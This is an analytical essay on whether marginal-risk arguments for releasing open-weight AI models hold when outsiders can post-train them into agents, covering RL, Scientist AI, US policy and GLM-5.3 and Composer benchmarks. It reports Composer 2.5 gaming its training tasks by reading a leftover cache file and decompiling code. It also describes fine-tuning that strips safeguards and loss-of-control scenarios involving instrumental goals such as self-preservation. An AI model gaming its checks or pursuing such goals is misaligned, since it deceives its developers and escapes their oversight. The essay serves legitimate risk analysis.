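# Marginal-risk arguments for open-weight AI models when later training can turn them into agents

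## Open weights, predictors and agents

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Developers and governments disagree about when to release capable models this way. A prominent argument for open release is that a model should be judged by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what people can already do without it. This argument is harder to apply when outsiders can train the model further. A model that mostly predicts text and answers questions at release may later become an agent, which uses tools and chooses actions over many steps to bring about a result.

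The weights, or parameters, of a neural network are the numbers that are adjusted during training and determine how the network turns an input into an output. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reports in the model card *GLM-5.3* that its open model has 753 billion of them. After training, the weights are a set of files, and anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the model. Developers of closed models keep the files on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that receives a customer's text and returns the model's output.

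### What publication allows and what it ends

People who download a model's weights can run it without asking permission. They can also fine-tune it (train it further on data of their choice), quantize it (store each number less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine) and share the result. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, the page for GLM-5.3 showed 410,074 downloads in a month, three fine-tuned versions and 37 quantized ones. This freedom is also useful for safety. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier.

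Publishing a model's weights also ends most of the control that a developer has over a closed model. A company that serves its model through an API can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, close accounts and filter inputs and outputs. Someone running a downloaded copy can leave the filters off, and the developer can't see how they use it. The developer also loses the ability to recall a version that turns out to be harmful. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million monthly downloads when Casper and colleagues wrote. A developer can stop hosting such a model, but it has no reliable way to recall copies that people have already downloaded.

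Safeguards inside the weights last somewhat longer than external filters. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone who downloads the weights gets the effects of that training too. But outsiders have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable such safeguards, and Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo them in any model. Tamper-resistant training can at best make this laborious. Researchers have also removed safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning services that some companies sell, but there the company can at least inspect the job and refuse it.

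### Prediction training and reinforcement learning

Suppose a program crashes whenever a user types a date in an unusual format. One model, given the bug report, can describe a fix. Another opens the source files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error message and keeps going until the bug is fixed. The two models may have nearly the same knowledge of programming. They differ largely in how their developers trained them.

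Large language models start with prediction training. The training program takes a passage from a huge, fixed collection of text and has the model assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It then computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.02 gives a loss of about 3.9, and 0.5 gives about 0.7. The program adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the loss, then repeats the process with the next passage. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used 15.5 trillion tokens in this stage for the model it describes in *Kimi K2* (2025).

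A model trained to predict text learns what programmers write after a bug report, so it can produce a plausible description of a fix. Training doesn't check whether the fix works. If a programmer in the training data proposed a mistaken fix, predicting that fix still lowers the loss.

Reinforcement learning (RL) belongs to post-training, the name for everything that follows the large prediction stage, and it proceeds differently:

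1. The training program gives the model the bug report and a sealed-off copy of the faulty software.
2. The model outputs a command, the computer executes it, and the program adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the attempt ends.
3. A set of tests runs. The attempt earns a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.
4. After several attempts, the program adjusts the weights so that the steps in successful attempts become more probable and the steps in failed ones less so.

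DeepSeek used a version of this called Group Relative Policy Optimization for the model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The method compares each attempt's reward with the average for all attempts at the same task. If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25, before rescaling.

The training examples now come from the model's own attempts, and the credit for each step depends on how the attempt ended. The model learns to run the tests before declaring the job finished because attempts that include this step succeed more often, whether or not the original training text recommended it. The reward can also come from people's ratings of answers, as it does for many chatbots, and training then favours whatever the raters approve of.

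### The three pillars of agency

The argument about open weights needs a more precise definition of "agent" than the everyday one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide agency into three parts, each a matter of degree. *Affordances* are the actions a system can take to change the world; a person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent they are. *Goal-directedness* is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program has it because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to match the probabilities in its data does not, though one that artificially gives one class double weight does. *Intelligence* covers knowledge, learning and reasoning. The model that describes the date fix has considerable intelligence but hardly any affordances or goal-directedness. The model that carries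 out the fix also has a command line to act through and a trained tendency towards passing tests.

Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs all three pillars to escape human control. A system with goals but no way to act on them cannot escape. One with knowledge and access but no preferences has no reason to resist a shutdown or gather resources, and one without much intelligence will plan badly. Removing any one pillar should therefore eliminate "most categories of loss-of-control risk". Their own design weakens two pillars because they think agency comes in degrees and safety measures should overlap.

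The claim is plausible for a system that stays as its developer built it. It applies much less to deliberate misuse, where a person supplies the goal. A missing pillar can also be added from outside the system. A language model trained only on human text is not goal-directed by this definition, but Bengio and colleagues observe that instruction tuning and RL from human feedback typically make it goal-directed. Someone can use even the untuned model to pursue a goal by writing that goal into its input at every step and acting on the output.

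### Scientist AI, a predictor by design

The same paper contains the clearest proposal for a model designed to remain a predictor, called Scientist AI. Its two components are a world model, which generates theories to explain a body of data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. The design treats "someone wrote X" as an observation and "X is true" as a separate hypothesis that might explain it, so that the system learns from human text without imitating the people who wrote it. Given the date fault and a proposed repair, it would return the probability that the repair works. It would keep no memory between questions.

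In July 2026 LawZero, a nonprofit where Yoshua Bengio is scientific director, published a formal safety case for the predictor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases the case on consequence-invariance, the requirement that no training signal depend on what happens in the world after the predictions are deployed. This excludes both RL aimed at real-world outcomes and less obvious feedback, such as choosing between versions of the model by their error after deployment.

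The argument has three steps. First, serious harm would require the predictor to understate danger in a coordinated way, either across many questions or by a very large margin. Second, only a tiny fraction, R, of the predictors that fit the data equally well would do this. Third, because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its predictions, it can increase that fraction only by accident, by some factor C. The probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R. With invented numbers, if R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, that probability is at most one in a million.

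The argument in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) depends on C and R being small. The paper gives reasons to expect this but no measurements from a trained system. It lists requirements for the step that sorts claims from facts but doesn't give a finished algorithm. LawZero calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. The case doesn't cover human misuse, honest errors or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor.

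Open weights would add a further gap, because consequence-invariance describes how the developer trains the model and does not prevent others from training it further. Someone who downloaded such a predictor and ran RL on it, rewarding it for fixing or breaking into software, would violate the condition on which the bound depends.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that conversion can be simple. In the section on avoiding emergent agency, they explain that feeding the system's outputs and fresh observations into its next query would turn it into an agent, which is why their design forbids it. They add that just asking for action plans could bring back instrumental goals, meaning subgoals such as self-preservation that help with almost any aim. They also describe a user who keeps asking what an agent would do to reach some goal and carries out each answer. They propose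 three safeguards against this: a second copy of the system as a guardrail, which blocks answers whose estimated probability of harm is too high; security around the system's use; and legal rules. The first two assume an operator who controls the deployment and wants the guardrail on, but once the weights are released, anyone who downloads them can be the operator.

Bengio has since become more optimistic about agents built this way. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he still described the foundation as a predictor that is not trained by RL. According to Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, he now believes that it can become a capable agent without losing its "safety guarantees", while critics doubt that the approach would be so solid in practice. If Bengio is right, a good predictor is close to being a good agent. This would help an operator who keeps the guardrail, but it would also make publishing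 the predictor's weights riskier, since others could turn the predictor into an agent without the guardrail.

### Prompting, scaffolding and further training

Prompting, scaffolding and further training can each turn a predictor into an agent. Prompting changes only the text that goes into the model, for instance by stating a goal and asking for the next step. A scaffold is an ordinary program that passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results to the model and repeats the cycle, also without changing the weights. Further training alters the weights, and therefore what the model tends to do at each step. Customers of a closed model can prompt it and build scaffolds around it while the developer monitors their use, but they would need the weights to train it further without restrictions.

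*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a scaffold alone could do with six open base models, which are models published as they were before post-training. The models worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults. The researchers presented each repair as a log for the model to continue. They began the log with three steps from an instruction-tuned model, after checking that these did not give away the solution. A program then ran whatever commands the base model wrote, for up to 30 steps. If the model got stuck repeating itself or submitted without editing anything, it received one short hint.

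In one of the two scaffolds, the strongest model, MiMo-V2.5-Base, fixed 37.7% of the faults in an average attempt, and the weakest, a Gemma 4 base model, fixed 7.1%, both with no change to their weights. MiMo-V2.5-Base was inconsistent, fixing 59.4% of the faults at least once in eight attempts but only 16.4% (82 of 500) every time. The layout of the text also had a large effect. On a sample of 100 faults, a Qwen3.5 base model's success rate rose from 4.3% to 33% when Qin and colleagues replaced a rigid data format with one that resembled an ordinary annotated log.

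So a base model in a loop already does some of what the second model does in the date example, but it tends to fall short on persistence. After a failed test, MiMo's base model made a valid new edit 28% of the time, compared with 57% for its post-trained version. The base model explicitly submitted a finished solution in 27% of attempts, compared with 89% for the post-trained version. The two versions ran in different scaffolds, and Qin and colleagues warn against attributing the differences to training alone. Still, training seems to add something that extra attempts cannot replace. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), models trained by RL stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew.

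### The open models of 2026

Most leading open-weight models of 2026 have already been trained as agents, so someone who downloads one does not need to turn a predictor into an agent. Moonshot AI had trained Kimi K2 with RL in real and simulated environments by July 2025, and *Kimi K2.5* (2026) presents its successor as an "agentic model" that can split a task among parallel copies. DeepSeek trained a separate expert model for each of several fields, including one called "agent", and merged them into DeepSeek-V4. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as its predecessor and credits post-training with every improvement, including those on long tasks. *Kimi K3* (2026) announced an open model of 2.8 trillion parameters, and The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI published the weights together with tools for running agents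 at scale.

The pure predictor is therefore partly hypothetical, and published base models are an imperfect substitute for it. Qin and colleagues also followed their own model through five stages of prediction training. The third stage added records resembling agents' work to the data, and the share of faults the model fixed per attempt rose from 10.2% to 27.3%, although that stage also taught it to handle longer inputs. A base model trained on such records has learned to predict what an agent does next, and in a scaffold, predicting an action is close to taking it. Scientist AI would be trained to treat the same records as evidence to explain. Any estimate of what an outside trainer could make of such a predictor has to rely on models that learn from these records differently.

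## The marginal-risk argument, premise by premise

In February 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and 23 colleagues proposed a method for judging how much open models add to existing dangers. Their paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, responded to warnings that such models would help people build biological weapons, run scams and break into computers. They objected that earlier studies often showed what a model could do without comparing it with what people could already do. They defined marginal risk as how much open models raise the risk of intentional misuse compared with closed models or older technology, such as web search. The group came from universities, civil-society groups and companies, including Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models.

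### Five properties of open models

Kapoor and colleagues begin with five differences between open and closed models. The first is broader access. A developer can limit who may use the weights, but such limits are hard to enforce. In early 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence, and the weights quickly leaked. The second is that users can customise the model by fine-tuning, quantising or pruning it (deleting parts of the network). The third is that users can adapt and run the model on their own hardware, so a hospital doesn't have to send patient records to the developer. The fourth is that the developer can't withdraw the weights. The fifth is that it can't monitor their use, although companies that run open models for customers could help with some monitoring.

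The benefits in the paper, such as innovation, scientific research and less dependence on a few companies, come mainly from access, customisability and local use. Many of the worries about misuse come from having no way to recall released weights or monitor their use. Customisability also adds to the risk, because the methods developers have used to improve models' performance in Thai can remove a model's refusals.

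### One threat in six steps

Kapoor and colleagues assess each kind of misuse separately. They adapted their six steps from threat modelling, which computer-security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. One of their two worked examples is automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find flaws in other software. It can find flaws for attackers to exploit or for defenders to repair.

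1. Name the threat and the people behind it. Here the attackers are individual hackers, small groups and state-sponsored teams who use a model to automate the search for flaws.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks it, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing break-ins. They also had a natural advantage, because they need only one exploitable flaw and defenders have to guard against them all.
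3. Describe the defences that exist without open models. Organisations layer their security so that one flaw doesn't expose the whole system. They run the same search tools as attackers and patch what they find, and some pay bounties to outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. The authors knew of no case in which malicious users had automated vulnerability detection with an open model. Sellers on the dark web advertised such tools, but it was unclear whether these used open models. The developer of a closed model can at least watch for misuse. But a request to find flaws in code may come from an attacker or a defender, and ChatGPT, a closed product, listed the flaws in a sample of code when asked.
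5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk. Google had already used language models to extend the reach of OSS-Fuzz, its fuzzing tool, and to explain what malicious files do. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers have.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The assessment assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and will invest in using them. It also assumes that the balance between attack and defence won't shift dramatically as models improve.

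The authors therefore judged the marginal risk to be low in early 2024. Their other example was sexual images of real people made without consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but with open image models, someone could fine-tune a model to depict a specific person, and non-experts could then use it on a laptop or even a phone. These images had already harmed people, and the authors saw no easy defence, so they called the marginal risk considerable.

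### How much the paper established

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six of them. They added that an incomplete study may still be right, but doesn't show by itself that open models increase the risk. Across several kinds of misuse, they found existing research "insufficient to effectively characterize the marginal risk". This finding is equally compatible with low risk and with a serious risk that nobody had measured well, though people sometimes treat it as evidence that open models are safe.

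While the evidence is thin, it matters a great deal who bears the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues lean towards placing it on people who want restrictions, recommending that governments impose heavy compliance costs on open developers only with sufficient justification. That default would be sensible for a product that its maker can recall, but it is harder to defend for model weights because the evidence of harm may arrive when nobody can reverse the release.

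The paper also lists limits of its method. The method offers no way to weigh the added benefits of a release against the added risk, and it doesn't count the downsides of keeping a model closed. It can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet. The paper also leaves out scenarios in which an AI system takes over, which it calls speculative. The six steps can therefore inform a decision about release but aren't enough to settle it.

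### The NTIA report and US policy since

The approach reached US policy in July 2024. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had asked for advice on open weights from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. After receiving 332 public comments, the agency published its answer. In NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a risk has to meet three conditions to count as marginal:

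- It is greater when the weights are open than when they are closed.
- It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for smaller AI models and for non-AI technology such as search engines. (Dual-use foundation models are, roughly, large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public safety.)
- Future models would add to the risk from weights that are already in circulation. This condition matters mainly for decisions about restricting publication.

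NTIA used the comparison to avoid stricter rules for open models than for other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It added that distributing an unsafe open model isn't wise just because equally unsafe systems exist.

NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but it did not rule out future ones. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act when the added risks substantially outweigh the added benefits. It also recommended tracking what it called the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining a capability and an open model matching it. Restrictions work best during that time, because a capability may be impossible to remove once it has appeared in open weights. NTIA acknowledged that most research is on models that are already public, so evidence for a restriction might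 come only after the release it should have prevented.

NTIA said little about agents. In an endnote on loss of human control, it explained that it couldn't discuss those risks in depth because the agents of 2024 could not independently carry out complex or open-ended tasks. It did suggest that the government watch agents' ability to manipulate the external environment as one indicator. Today's leading open models are already trained for long tasks with tools when they are released, so NTIA's reason for postponing the subject no longer holds.

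Since then, US policy has moved away from the report. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to the US Code notes on CustomsMobile. He issued his own order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It sets up a voluntary scheme in which the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of cyber capabilities. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The section on the scheme does not authorise a mandatory licence for publishing a model.

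Open-weight models may be exempt even from this voluntary scheme. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported in August that the scheme would not apply to them, citing three people familiar with the policy. A blanket exemption goes further than NTIA, which opposed restrictions for the time being but wanted the government to set criteria for which models should be tested before developers publish the weights. Without such testing, officials would have little basis for estimating how much risk a new release adds.

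The policy was still unsettled in late 2026. In July an unnamed senior official had left open later action on open models because of concerns about China, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026). At the same briefing the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, spoke of strengthening the US open-source ecosystem. By mid-October the administration hadn't published its framework, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed the range of models it covers among the unanswered questions. In December *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.

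### The case for release as four premises

Neither Kapoor and colleagues nor NTIA present the case for release as a formal argument, but its main parts fit into four premises:

1. Only the harm that a release adds counts against it.
2. Existing tools already give people most of the dangerous capability that the model offers.
3. Defences further down the chain, such as spam filters, software patches and controls on laboratory materials, can absorb most of the rest.
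4. Openness has large benefits.

If all four premises hold, the benefits of a release probably exceed the harm it adds, and the developer should be free to publish. Kapoor and colleagues defend versions of the second and third premises for vulnerability detection but reject them for intimate images.

Marginal risk is a difference between two expected harms:

M = E[H | R] − E[H | N]

Let H be the total harm of a given kind over some period, for example the damage from cyberattacks in a year. R is the world in which the developer publishes the weights, and N is the world in which it doesn't. E is the expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by probability. The marginal risk, M, is E[H | R] − E[H | N]. If G is the benefits, measured on the same scale as H, release is the better choice when E[G | R] − E[G | N] is greater than M. M depends heavily on which other tools people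 have in N, and on whether another developer would publish a similar model anyway.

A simplified estimate of the expected harm from a threat such as cyberattacks is n × s × (1 − d) × c, where n is the number of attempted attacks, s is the share that would succeed without defences, d is the share of those that defences stop, and c is the damage from each attack that gets through. The second premise implies that a release hardly changes n and s. The third implies that d stays high, or rises enough to make up for any increase in n or s.

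The table shows how this works with invented numbers, taking c as $1 million throughout.

| Situation | Attempts (n) | Would succeed (s) | Stopped (d) | Expected harm | Marginal risk (M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 1,000 | 10% | 90% | $10 million | – |
| Released model gives slightly better advice | 1,000 | 11% | 90% | $11 million | $1 million |
| Outsiders train it into an agent | 5,000 | 11% | 90% | $55 million | $45 million |
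| The same agent overloads the defences | 5,000 | 11% | 80% | $110 million | $100 million |
| Defenders adapt to the same agent | 5,000 | 11% | 98% | $11 million | $1 million |

In the third case, the agent is no better at any single attack than someone following the model's advice. The marginal risk is 45 times as large only because each attacker can make more attempts. In the last case, better defences bring the marginal risk back to $1 million, so the argument for release can still hold when the model can be trained into an agent, but it depends much more on the third premise.

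### When the model supplies work

Further training doesn't affect the first premise, which is a rule about what to count. The fourth premise depends on people changing the model, since many of the benefits come from fine-tuning it for a language, a company or a research project. Further training is a bigger problem for the second and third premises. Their supporters usually rely on tests of the model as released or on the record of misuse so far, and so treat the model as fixed. To be consistent, anyone who counts fine-tuning by outsiders towards the benefits in the fourth premise has to count it towards the risks as well.

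Early disputes about the second premise mostly concerned access to information. Gopal and colleagues warned in 2023 that open language models could provide accurate information about pathogens that might cause a pandemic. Kapoor and colleagues respond, crediting Guha and colleagues, that the same information is available on the internet. They also cite two studies from January 2024, by Mouton and colleagues at RAND and Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI. Both found that language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack compared with the internet alone.

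Comparing a model with the internet is a fair test of a system that answers questions, but an agent also carries out the steps. In the vulnerability example, a search engine can find an explanation of a buffer overflow (a program writes more data into a block of memory than it can hold), and a chatbot can point to one in a page of code. A capable agent could search thousands of files, write an attack for each suspected flaw, run it on a test copy of the software and discard the attacks that fail. Even if all the information it used were already public, the agent would save the attacker many hours of skilled work, which a test of access to information alone would not measure.

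In 2024, NTIA doubted that open models would make much difference to cyberattacks, partly because hackers might not want to spend the time and effort needed to build them into their methods. An agent that does most of the work itself weakens this reason. NTIA also thought that fine-tuning on cyber tasks might be especially useful to attackers who operate often enough to have rich training data and environments for experiments, which are much the same things that reinforcement learning needs.

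The second premise is more likely to hold after a model is turned into an agent for biological weapons than for cyberattacks, where an attacker can do nearly everything on a computer. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that access to information isn't the main barrier to a biological attack, and NTIA points out that someone still has to produce the pathogen, which takes expertise and laboratory equipment. An agent that acts only through a computer could help with planning and purchasing, but it couldn't do the laboratory work itself.

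Whether the third premise holds depends on what kind of defence people rely on. Some defences take little extra work per attack. A software patch closes a flaw to every attacker who tries it, and a spam filter can check a million messages about as well as a thousand. Other defences take human time for every case. Kapoor and colleagues mention that AI-generated child sexual abuse material may overwhelm the police, and NTIA raises a similar concern about the scale of cyberattacks. If agents multiply the number of attempts, investigators and emergency response teams are likely to fall behind first, unless they can hand some of the work to their own agents.

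A test of the model as released could mislead an assessor most when the model is predictor-like. Scientist AI, for example, might seem to add little to existing hacking tools, so an assessor who tested it could accept the second premise and miss what an outside trainer might build from the weights. This mistake is less likely with most strong open models of 2026, because ordinary tests can detect much of the agency they already have, though further training may add more.

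### The reply from customisability

Defenders of the marginal-risk approach can reasonably reply that it also covers models that outsiders can turn into agents. Customisability is one of the five properties that Kapoor and colleagues list, and they state that users can fine-tune away a model's safeguards. In their worked example on intimate images, the marginal risk was considerable largely because of what users could do by fine-tuning the models after release. The final step of their method requires an assessor to state assumptions about how models will improve. The definition of a dual-use foundation model that NTIA took from Biden's order likewise includes models that someone could easily modify to perform well at dangerous tasks.

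The reply is right about the logic. In the formula, E[H | R] is the expected harm if the weights are public, including harm from anything people do with them, such as further training. An assessor who counts only the model's capability at release is misapplying the method, but the method itself doesn't need to change.

But correcting the mistake changes almost every step of the vulnerability example. The list of attackers would have to include people with the skill and money to run reinforcement learning, and anyone they give the resulting model to. The existing risk would have to include agents attackers can already use. A lack of known misuse would be weaker evidence, since outsiders may need months to train and distribute a new version. The assessor would also have to ask whether defenders could handle many more attempts, and justify the assumption that attack and defence will stay in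 balance.

The estimate would also go out of date. Training methods improve and computing gets cheaper, so an outside trainer may get more from the same weights two years after release than on the first day. Defences may also improve over that period, so M could rise or fall. Since a developer can't recall published weights, it has to get the forecast roughly right before release, which requires knowing how much agency outsiders can add to the weights and at what cost.

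## How far later training can turn released weights into agents

To turn published weights into an agent, an outside trainer needs a scaffold for the model to work in, many tasks that a program can check, and enough computing power for the model to attempt each task many times. The training loop is the same as in the date example, and the hard parts are getting it started and supplying it with good tasks.

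### Demonstrations and environments

If a model fails all eight attempts at a task, no attempt beats the average reward of 0, so the weights don't change. They also don't change if the model solves the task every time. In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) describe a system that tracks how often the model solves each task and discards the ones it always solves or always fails. Their company, Prime Intellect, used it to train a 106-billion-parameter model from a base model that Z.ai had published.

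Trainers therefore usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect records of successful work by other agents and train the model to predict each step, as in pretraining but on a small, specialized set of text. Once the model succeeds some of the time, trainers can switch to RL. Guidance during the model's attempts can also help, and *Agent-RLVR* (2025) found that its method depended on it.

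Each task also needs an environment. For programming, this is an isolated computer with faulty or unfinished software on it and tests to run at the end. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from the programming-tool company Cursor, describes one way to produce many environments. An agent takes a working program that has many tests and deletes one feature. The model being trained has to rebuild the feature, and the tests determine its reward. Z.ai also had agents build environments for GLM-5.3, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The company accepted a grader's verdicts only if the grader passed a correct solution and failed an untouched or unfinished one.

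Training environments with loopholes reward the wrong behaviour. During Composer 2.5's training, the model found a leftover cache file and extracted a deleted function's signature from it. In another task, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an interface it was supposed to work out for itself. Cursor found these tricks with monitoring tools. A less careful trainer could pay for a long run and get a model that is mainly good at passing tests.

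### Computing power, skill and money

A university group or a determined individual could afford the cheapest runs. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports training an 8-billion-parameter model on agent tasks in about 72 hours on four H200s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. That is about 288 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). If an H200 rents for $3 an hour, the run costs less than $900, not counting failed experiments.

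RL is sometimes a small part of the total. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 GPU-hours for the RL run behind its released model, about 17,200 for SFT and about 35,000 for further prediction training. At the same assumed price, the RL would cost about $2,300 and the SFT about $52,000. These figures leave out tests, retries and abandoned runs. The model also reasons through problems but is not an agent. Agents' attempts tend to be longer, and each one occupies a separate computer while it runs.

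Larger models need much more compute. Prime Intellect used up to 512 H200s for INTELLECT-3, which would cost about $37,000 a day at $3 per GPU-hour. Cursor trained a trillion-parameter model on GPUs in three regions, alongside a platform on which a single cluster can manage hundreds of thousands of virtual computers. Based on these figures, a funded start-up can train a mid-sized open model into an agent, but only a rich company or a state can do the same with the largest models.

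The cost of skill is harder to estimate. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in an essay also called *GLM-5.3* that developers cannot simply copy RL environments, the infrastructure to run them and the methods for combining them from a rival's outputs. He credits much of GLM-5.3's success to an exceptionally good team. But outsiders can increasingly buy or download what that team had to build. Prime Intellect has published its training framework and environments, and Lambert reports, with large uncertainty, that American data companies sell environments to Chinese developers. Fireworks AI rents out a hosted RL platform, which Cursor used for its training, according to a Moonshot AI statement reproduced by Willison (2026). Such a host could check what its customers are training, but developers don't have to use one.

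Agents are also taking over some of the skilled work. Cursor uses earlier versions of its model to set up environments for training the next one. GLM-5.3 scores 39.8 on PostTrainBench, which tests how well an agent can post-train another model without help. As these abilities improve, a lack of expertise will be less of a barrier to outside training.

The cost of training matters less once somebody shares the result. A trained agent is a set of files like the original model, so one group can pay for the training and everyone else can download the agent for free. Prime Intellect, for example, published INTELLECT-3's weights. An assessor estimating how many people could use an agent made from a given model therefore has to consider what the best-resourced trainer willing to publish could make. A typical attacker's budget is a poor guide to this. In the earlier formula for expected harm, a shared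 agent can increase n, the number of attempts, by enabling attempts by people who could never have trained it.

Nobody can take back a derivative model once it is published, but many capable trainers won't share theirs. According to Cursor's *Composer* page, customers can use Composer 2.5 only in Cursor's own products. Companies that spend heavily on an agent usually want to sell access to it, and a criminal group might prefer to keep its version secret.

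### GLM-5.3 and the room left in GLM-5.2

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, from August 2026, is the clearest recent measure of how much post-training can add to an already strong model. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which came out on 22 June. GMI Cloud's *GLM-5.3 Ships as the Strongest Coding Model Among Open-Weight Labs* cites Z.ai as saying that it spent about a month adding environments, varying the tasks more and increasing the computing power devoted to them.

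The table uses scores from the *GLM-5.3* model card. The last column gives the gain as a share of the gap between GLM-5.2's score and 100, because a model that already scores 80 can gain at most 20 points.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Gain | Share of the remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 3.0 (command-line tasks) | 4.6 | 28.3 | 23.7 | 25% |
| SWE-Marathon (very long software tasks) | 19.4 | 42.5 | 23.1 | 29% |
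| DeepSWE (long software tasks) | 46.2 | 66.9 | 20.7 | 38% |
| ExploitBench (attacks on hardened software) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 30.0 | 40% |
| CyberGym (finding software flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 7.3 | 32% |
| Agents' Last Exam (tasks of up to eight hours) | 23.8 | 28.5 | 4.7 | 6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 54.7 | 62.5 | 7.8 | 17% |

Post-training seems to have added more persistence than knowledge, though part of the contrast comes from where the scores started. The score on Terminal Bench 3.0 became six times as high, while the score on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, rose by only a seventh. CyberGym gained slightly fewer points than Humanity's Last Exam but closed nearly twice as much of the remaining distance to a perfect score. By that measure, Humanity's Last Exam still improved less than most of the agent tests, but the gap is much narrower.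 Agents' Last Exam is an exception, since it consists of long tasks but its score hardly changed.

Humanity's Last Exam is also an imperfect test of knowledge when the model has tools, because an agent that searches better will answer more questions without knowing more. Some separate evidence suggests that GLM-5.3's knowledge is relatively weak. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model's accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, was 34%, well below that of other top models.

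GLM-5.3 seems to choose better steps than GLM-5.2, as well as keep going for longer. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks in attacking software, GLM-5.2 completed 29 tasks in two hours and 39 in six, while GLM-5.3 completed 105 in two hours. If the extra training had only taught the model to keep going, giving GLM-5.2 six hours should have closed much more of the gap. Z.ai had deliberately rewarded finding flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them grew faster than the company expected.

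GLM-5.3 shows how much room for improvement remained in GLM-5.2. Anyone judging GLM-5.2 from its June scores would have missed more than half of the ExploitBench performance that the same base model reached in August. But Z.ai did the training with its own environments, staff and training system. An outsider starting from GLM-5.2's weights would have needed similar resources, so GLM-5.3 doesn't show that an outsider could have matched it.

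### Composer, an agent from another company's weights

Cursor built Composer 2, released in March 2026, from another company's model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases of training. Cursor first continued prediction training on mostly code data, ending with a short round of SFT. It then ran RL on realistic programming tasks, with the same tools the finished model would have in Cursor's product. The model also learned to summarise its own work when a task involved more text than it could take in. Because the final reward applied to the summaries too, training reinforced those that kept the important information.

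Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi K2.5 weights as Composer 2 and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks. The scores below come from Cursor's own scaffold, and the figures in brackets are Moonshot AI's for Kimi K2.5.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3 | 36.0 | 61.3 | – |
| CursorBench 3.1 (harder tasks) | – | 52.2 | 63.2 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 (73.0) | 73.7 | 79.8 |
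| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 47.3 (50.8) | 61.7 | 69.3 |

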